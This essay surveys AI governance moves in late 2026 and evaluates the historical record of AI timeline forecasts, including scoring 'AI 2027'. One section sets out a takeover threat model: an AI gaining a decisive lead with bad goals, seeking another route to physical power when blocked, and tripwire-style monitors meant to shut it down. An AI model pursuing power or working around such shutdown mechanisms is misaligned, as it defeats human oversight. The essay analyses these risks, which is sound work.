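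The US federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what Trump calls "Super Intelligence", in which the companies agreed to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding (webindia123 2026, *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*), but it creates no legal rules (Kanchwala 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

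Stronger AI laws may follow. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November after candidates from both parties campaigned on AI. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that strong legislation had become much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it and AI seemed to have decided few races.

International statements have come quickly, but none is binding. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries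 to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026).

China's planning agency said in November that the country would speed up AI legislation, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). The same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay is not policy, but it is hard to reconcile with the assumption that governments would not understand the danger until it was over. Amodei welcomes a new hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other.

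The forecast that governments and the public would notice too late has therefore *failed* on the noticing and is *open* on the lateness.

### Can developers agree to slow down?

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people. They argue that competition has benefits but humanity must keep control of its own future. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and passing each one would require proof of adequate safeguards. The first would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They suggest tracking progress by perplexity, as in the figures Pachocki published. Constantin points out that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

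Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He offered to work on shared measures but argued that this one misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company that made that shift could stay under the limit and keep improving its models after pretraining.

Amodei's proposals, published on the same day as Altman and Brockman's, are more specific. He wants laws that require risk assessments, testing and audits, and outside evaluators inside each company with employee-like access. He also wants to limit how fast AI can improve AI. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, relays a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

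If a developer takes 90 days to train such a model and can't begin the next until the wait is over, a 14-day wait would slow the cycle by about 13 per cent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by 40 to 50 per cent. The true effect would be smaller, because the previous model can continue doing research during the wait.

Critics who share Amodei's worry think this is far too little. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also writes that with the right choices the risks can be very small. *On Dario’s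 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that Amodei asserts this kind of optimism without arguing for it. Lifland's objection is hard to answer unless a year or two of extra safety research would be enough, and nobody knows whether it would.

Even talking about restraint carries a legal risk that the early writers did not foresee. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. A law that imposed the same limit on every company would avoid the problem, since the companies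 would not have to agree on anything.

These proposals revive an old idea. Armstrong and colleagues suggested in 2013 that teams could agree to take more care than the race would otherwise allow. In 2011 Tallinn wanted "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it departed from expected behaviour, and developers now run monitors with a similar purpose. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) had already proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Bostrom thought this more realistic than trying to ban a whole field. His approach has held up better than any plan for a small secret team, and a limit that rises as monitoring improves applies it directly.

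Anthropic's 14-day rule restricts capabilities research but not safety research, and the two are hard to separate because the same experiment often serves both. For example, training models on human ratings began largely as safety research, and it also made ChatGPT good enough to sell.

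## What does the record teach about forecasting?

Any rule for slowing AI research depends on a forecast of how soon the technology will become dangerous. People have predicted dates for this since the 1950s, and dates are easier to check than most of the early writers' other predictions.

### Who was early and who was late?

I. J. Good changed his forecast several times. In 1962 he guessed that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978 (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016). By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. Herbert Simon, another AI pioneer, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Experts then grew cautious, and a later search for published forecasts that gave a date found only three from 1971 to 1992.

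The futurists of the 1990s were bolder. In a 1998 paper, Bostrom argued for expecting superintelligence in the first third of the 21st century. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* quotes a 2001 forecast in which Yudkowsky expected his small team's AI to pass human level between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

In 2012 Hanson tried a different method. He estimated that AI research in the area he knew best had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human ability in twenty years. Most of the experienced researchers he asked gave similar answers. At that pace, covering the whole distance would take two to four centuries. Katja Grace and colleagues have since surveyed AI researchers several times, asking when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people.

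| Forecaster | Made in | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Superintelligence | By about 2033 |
| Yudkowsky | 2001 | AI beyond human level | 2005 to 2020 |
| Hanson | 2012 | Human-level AI, at the past pace | In two to four centuries |
| AI researchers | 2016 | AI better at every task | Even odds by 2061 |
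| AI researchers | 2023 | AI better at every task | Even odds by 2047 |

Good's and Yudkowsky's forecasts were too early, Vinge's and Bostrom's could still be right, and Hanson's looks much too late. If AI passes human level at everything in 2030, Yudkowsky's guess of 2010 will have allowed about a third of the time needed, and Hanson's estimate will have been 11 to 22 times too long. Bostrom had become more cautious by 2014. His book reported surveys with a median of 2040 for human-level AI, and he thought the experts had put too little probability on later dates.

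The surveys show how little thought may lie behind such numbers. Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT spread, the date by which researchers expected machines to beat people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to do every job, and the answer was 2116. A machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap came from the wording of the question.

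Professional forecasters did no better on AI. In 2021 the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt paid a group of them to predict the best AI score on a set of competition mathematics problems a year later. They predicted about 13 per cent, and the actual score was 50. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions, gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of Olympiad gold by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6. Yudkowsky's forecast of 16 per cent was better, at about seven times the superforecasters' figure. More recent corrections have mostly brought dates closer. Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

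### Why are the dates so unreliable?

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, analysed 95 dated forecasts made between 1950 and 2012. Excluding dates after 2100, the experts' forecasts had a standard deviation of 26 years and the non-experts' 27. More than a third of all the forecasts put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, and those that had already failed followed the same pattern. Bostrom's explanation is that two decades is near enough to attract attention and far enough away for the missing breakthroughs to seem possible.

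The collection of forecasts may reflect the views of a small social circle. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the individual forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, the futurists who gathered around the Extropians and SL4 lists, or people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He also thinks people exaggerate how optimistic the early field was. Marvin Minsky was famously quoted in 1970 as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied saying it. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42 per cent expected human-level AI to take more than fifty years.

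Armstrong and colleagues blame poor AI forecasts more on the task than on the forecasters. Experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do, but nobody gets to practise predicting the arrival of AI. Work that needs only effort and money is also easier to predict than work that needs a new idea. As an example of the latter, they asked how anyone would forecast the date of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. An Anthropic employee working with the company's Claude models found a proof in November 2026, after years in which developers had bought much of their progress with larger computers. Deep learning has made some insights depend on spending, which should make them somewhat easier to predict, although Steinhardt's forecasters still missed badly over a single year.

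Armstrong and colleagues also tested the detailed predictions for 2009 in the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book. Nine volunteers judged 172 statements, and 42 per cent of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true", which is impressive for such specific claims. Kurzweil's scores were much higher in reviews he commissioned himself, at 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that people should trust his model, in which computing power keeps growing exponentially, more than his judgement.

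### Who won the old argument?

To avoid picking convenient quotations, the pseudonymous reviewer 1a3orn drew on a single book, the record of the two men's debate, for *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023). 1a3orn looked for claims that later events could test and asked whose followers those events would have surprised more. Of the five claims that were fairly easy to judge, Yudkowsky won two, on Cyc and on whether AI would arrive before brain emulation. Hanson won three, on whether AIs could share knowledge, whether projects could share improvements, and how much hardware mattered. 1a3orn judged Hanson's record a little better but warned that the sample was small.

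The margin is fragile because the two calls on sharing are nearly the same question, and the figures on algorithms that Anthropic released in 2026 have weakened the call on hardware. Counting the sharing calls as one and splitting the hardware point would put Yudkowsky ahead by 2.5 to 1.5. None of the five calls settles the two men's main dispute, which was whether one AI would suddenly outgrow the rest of the world.

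Other claims, such as Yudkowsky's estimate that about ten insights were missing, were too vague to score. If he meant that the final design would be simple, the Transformer supports his view. If he meant that a few breakthroughs would account for most of the progress, 1a3orn thinks the steady accumulation of small improvements favours Hanson. Yudkowsky later recalled arguing in the debate that fairly simple designs would work across many fields. 1a3orn searched the book but couldn't find the example Yudkowsky remembered using. The book does contain a claim that human-level AI would have broad abilities, but nothing clear about simplicity.

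Honest people can misjudge their own forecasts because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, we unconsciously edit our memories of them to match what happened. A reader of 1a3orn's review distinguished forecasters from astrologers, whose skill is writing things that later look like correct predictions. The reader suggested that if people still argue about the result after the date has passed, the prediction may have been astrology.

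*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* used the opposite method. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, wrote it in 2022, when Yudkowsky was saying that humanity was almost certain to die. Garfinkel thought too many people were simply adopting that estimate, so he collected Yudkowsky's misses, which he called "cherry-picked". He considered the forecast of nanotechnology by 2010 and the 2001 forecast of AI clear misses. Three others, including Yudkowsky's confidence in a sudden takeoff, were more open to dispute.

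Selected misses can't establish a forecaster's success rate, because someone who makes fifty claims and gets 80 per cent of them right still leaves ten misses for a critic to find. Defenders also objected that Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast and has long disowned it, and that he had called the 2001 date only a guess that depended on funding. Garfinkel's account of the takeoff claim also leaves out a qualification. He wrote that Yudkowsky found it at least plausible for economic output to grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. In the passage Garfinkel quotes in a note, Yudkowsky says that this "doesn't sound right" for anything but the final stage, and expects some years of development first.

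Garfinkel replied that most twenty-year-olds with odd opinions do not start an organisation based on them. He also thought the two forecasts were similar, because in both Yudkowsky was unusually confident that a new technology would soon kill everyone.

Richard Ngo objected on different grounds. He argued that people who never make bold claims have no failed ones on their record, so "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for a pioneer. He would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and still take his ideas more seriously than almost anyone's. Rohin Shah answered that the exact probabilities matter to people choosing what to work on. Preventing extinction by a pandemic would matter in only one future in 10,000 if AI were 99.99 per cent certain to kill everyone, but in half of futures if the probability were 50 per cent.

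Looking back on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel agreed with some of the criticism. He said he should have explained that he had used the first examples that came to mind, and should have either defended or dropped his conclusion about how far to trust Yudkowsky. He might also have left out the example about coherence arguments. He stood by his view that Yudkowsky tends towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. The dates support that view, although the Olympiad bet shows that the more dramatic forecast is sometimes the better one.

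### Does the argument break if one step fails?

Suppose that a disaster requires four things: a fast takeoff, a decisive lead, bad goals and a way to gain physical power. If each has a 70 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24

and if any one of them turns out to be impossible, the total drops to zero.

Now suppose that each step has a substitute that works half the time when the first route fails. Each step then has a chance of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.85, and all four steps together have a chance of 0.85⁴, or 52 per cent. If someone shows that one of the main routes is impossible, that step's chance falls to 0.5 and the total falls to 31 per cent rather than to zero.

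The early argument combined steps that had substitutes with steps that didn't. Yudkowsky said in his 2008 chapter that an AI whose path was blocked would look for another, so the step to physical power had substitutes. The assumption of bad goals had none, because an AI with good goals would not cause the disaster. Whether the argument needed a fast takeoff is disputed. Garfinkel calls it arguably the central premise of the classic arguments, while his critics answer that the danger is much the same whether takeoff lasts a week or a few years. Bostrom's book used speed to explain how one project could get so far ahead. Writers such as Karnofsky later gave the fullest treatment of the slower route, in which many copies of an AI gain power together. An argument repaired after the event may be sound, but the original forecast shouldn't get credit for the repair.

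Multiplying probabilities can also make the total too low. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate. At 50 per cent each, they gave Trump about a 2 per cent chance, and he won the nomination. A candidate who survives the first three stages has shown strengths that make the next three easier. Yudkowsky calls the failure to account for this the multiple-stage fallacy. An AI that had already outpaced every rival would probably be good at gaining physical power too, so 70 per cent may be too low for the last step. At 95 per cent, the total for the simple chain would rise from 24 to 33 per cent.

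### Do the proposed lessons work?

1a3orn's lesson from Hanson is that forecasters should rely on ideas that have already made successful predictions. Hanson used ordinary economics to predict, correctly, that AI designs would converge and that rivals would share improvements. Yudkowsky inferred from human evolution that AI would need little hardware, and was mostly wrong. But a good record in one area may not carry over to another. Hanson's forecast of two to four centuries also came from a conventional method. The scientists who planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field of AI its name, had an excellent record of solving hard problems with formal models, yet they expected a significant advance on problems such as language in one summer. Armstrong and colleagues think any reasonable observer would have trusted them over Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in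 computing, who correctly predicted in 1965 that the optimism would fade.

A second lesson is that current AI designs seem to be a poor guide to future ones until something works, and then a good guide for several years. Projecting the present forward misled Yudkowsky, who assumed that AI projects would stay incompatible, and Hanson, who backed Cyc. Since about 2020, it has worked well. In August 2021, before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026 that assumed ever larger language models. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) calls it "frighteningly accurate", though Kokotajlo has said that AI propaganda proved less effective than he feared. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecasts extended the same trends. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of his eight major predictions as on track, four as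 undecided, and one as clearly wrong, his expectation that open models would fade.

It also helps to judge a predicted result separately from the predicted way of reaching it. Good expected machines to speed up the design of machines, which has happened, though a single clever machine didn't start it. But a forecaster can take this separation too far, because if any process will do, almost nothing that happens along the way can count against the forecast. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that Vinge wrote in 1983 that the process leading to the Singularity could not yet be predicted and was "not important". The paper also describes the historian Henry Adams, who started from the growth of coal output and concluded in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. His date now looks remarkable, but he deserves very little credit for it because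 coal had nothing to do with recent progress in AI.

Fisher and Severini argue that believers and sceptics disagree less about the technology than about how history works, for example whether technological progress always accelerates. That would explain why both sides so often read the same news about AI as confirming what they already thought. Forecasters can guard against this by writing down in advance what would count as a miss. The annual State of AI Report does this, and grades its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A hit rate means little without knowing how hard the questions were, so it is better to attach probabilities as well. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions of this kind. One, made with 80 per cent confidence, was that AI would still be unable to play a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. That prediction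 had failed by June, but about one in five predictions made with 80 per cent confidence should fail, so a single miss does not show poor forecasting.

### Scoring "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, the April 2025 scenario, is more likely to be proved wrong than anything from the early period because its predictions are more specific. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, says in an AXRP interview, *50* (2026), that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones are useful even when each is unlikely.

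*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that, on quantitative measures, AI had progressed at about 65 per cent of the pace the scenario predicted. The scenario predicted that the best score on a programming test would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The leading American companies were at most two months apart, whereas the scenario had put the leader three to nine months ahead. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that a prediction about AI's use of ordinary computer programs came true about a month late and three percentage points short.

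Scoring even a numerical forecast requires judgement. A simple average over the 15 predictions gives 75 per cent and the median is 84, but seven of the 15 concern compute, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories instead. Because the graph they first published contained an error, progress on METR's time horizon can be read as either slightly ahead of schedule or a third behind it. They were also marking their own work, as Kurzweil did. Unlike him, they gave themselves a mediocre mark, and they published the spreadsheet so that others could check it. In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the overall figure to about 75 per cent.

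The average also hid AI's boost to research, the measure that mattered most to the scenario. One critic noted that, by the group's own estimate, this boost had reached only 17 per cent of what they had predicted. After METR published its findings on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from them, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have had, which put the real world five months ahead of the scenario. Much of METR's evidence is secret, so outsiders can't fully check this estimate.

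The group's dates have moved a lot. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), three of the group's authors repeatedly delayed their dates for the automation of coding during 2025, and two of them moved theirs earlier in early 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's dates became slightly earlier again in August, and in November everyone who wrote the update expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

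Changing one's mind is not a fault in a forecaster, but good forecasts should not drift in a predictable direction. If p is today's probability, then

average of tomorrow's p = today's p

because anyone who expects to raise the number tomorrow ought to raise it now. Three revisions in a row towards earlier dates are a mild sign that the first ones were too small.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also admitted that their main method had "huge weaknesses". The method extrapolated METR's time horizon, but nobody knows what horizon an AI needs before a company can do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work. The scenario's central prediction is superintelligence by the end of 2027, thirteen months from now.
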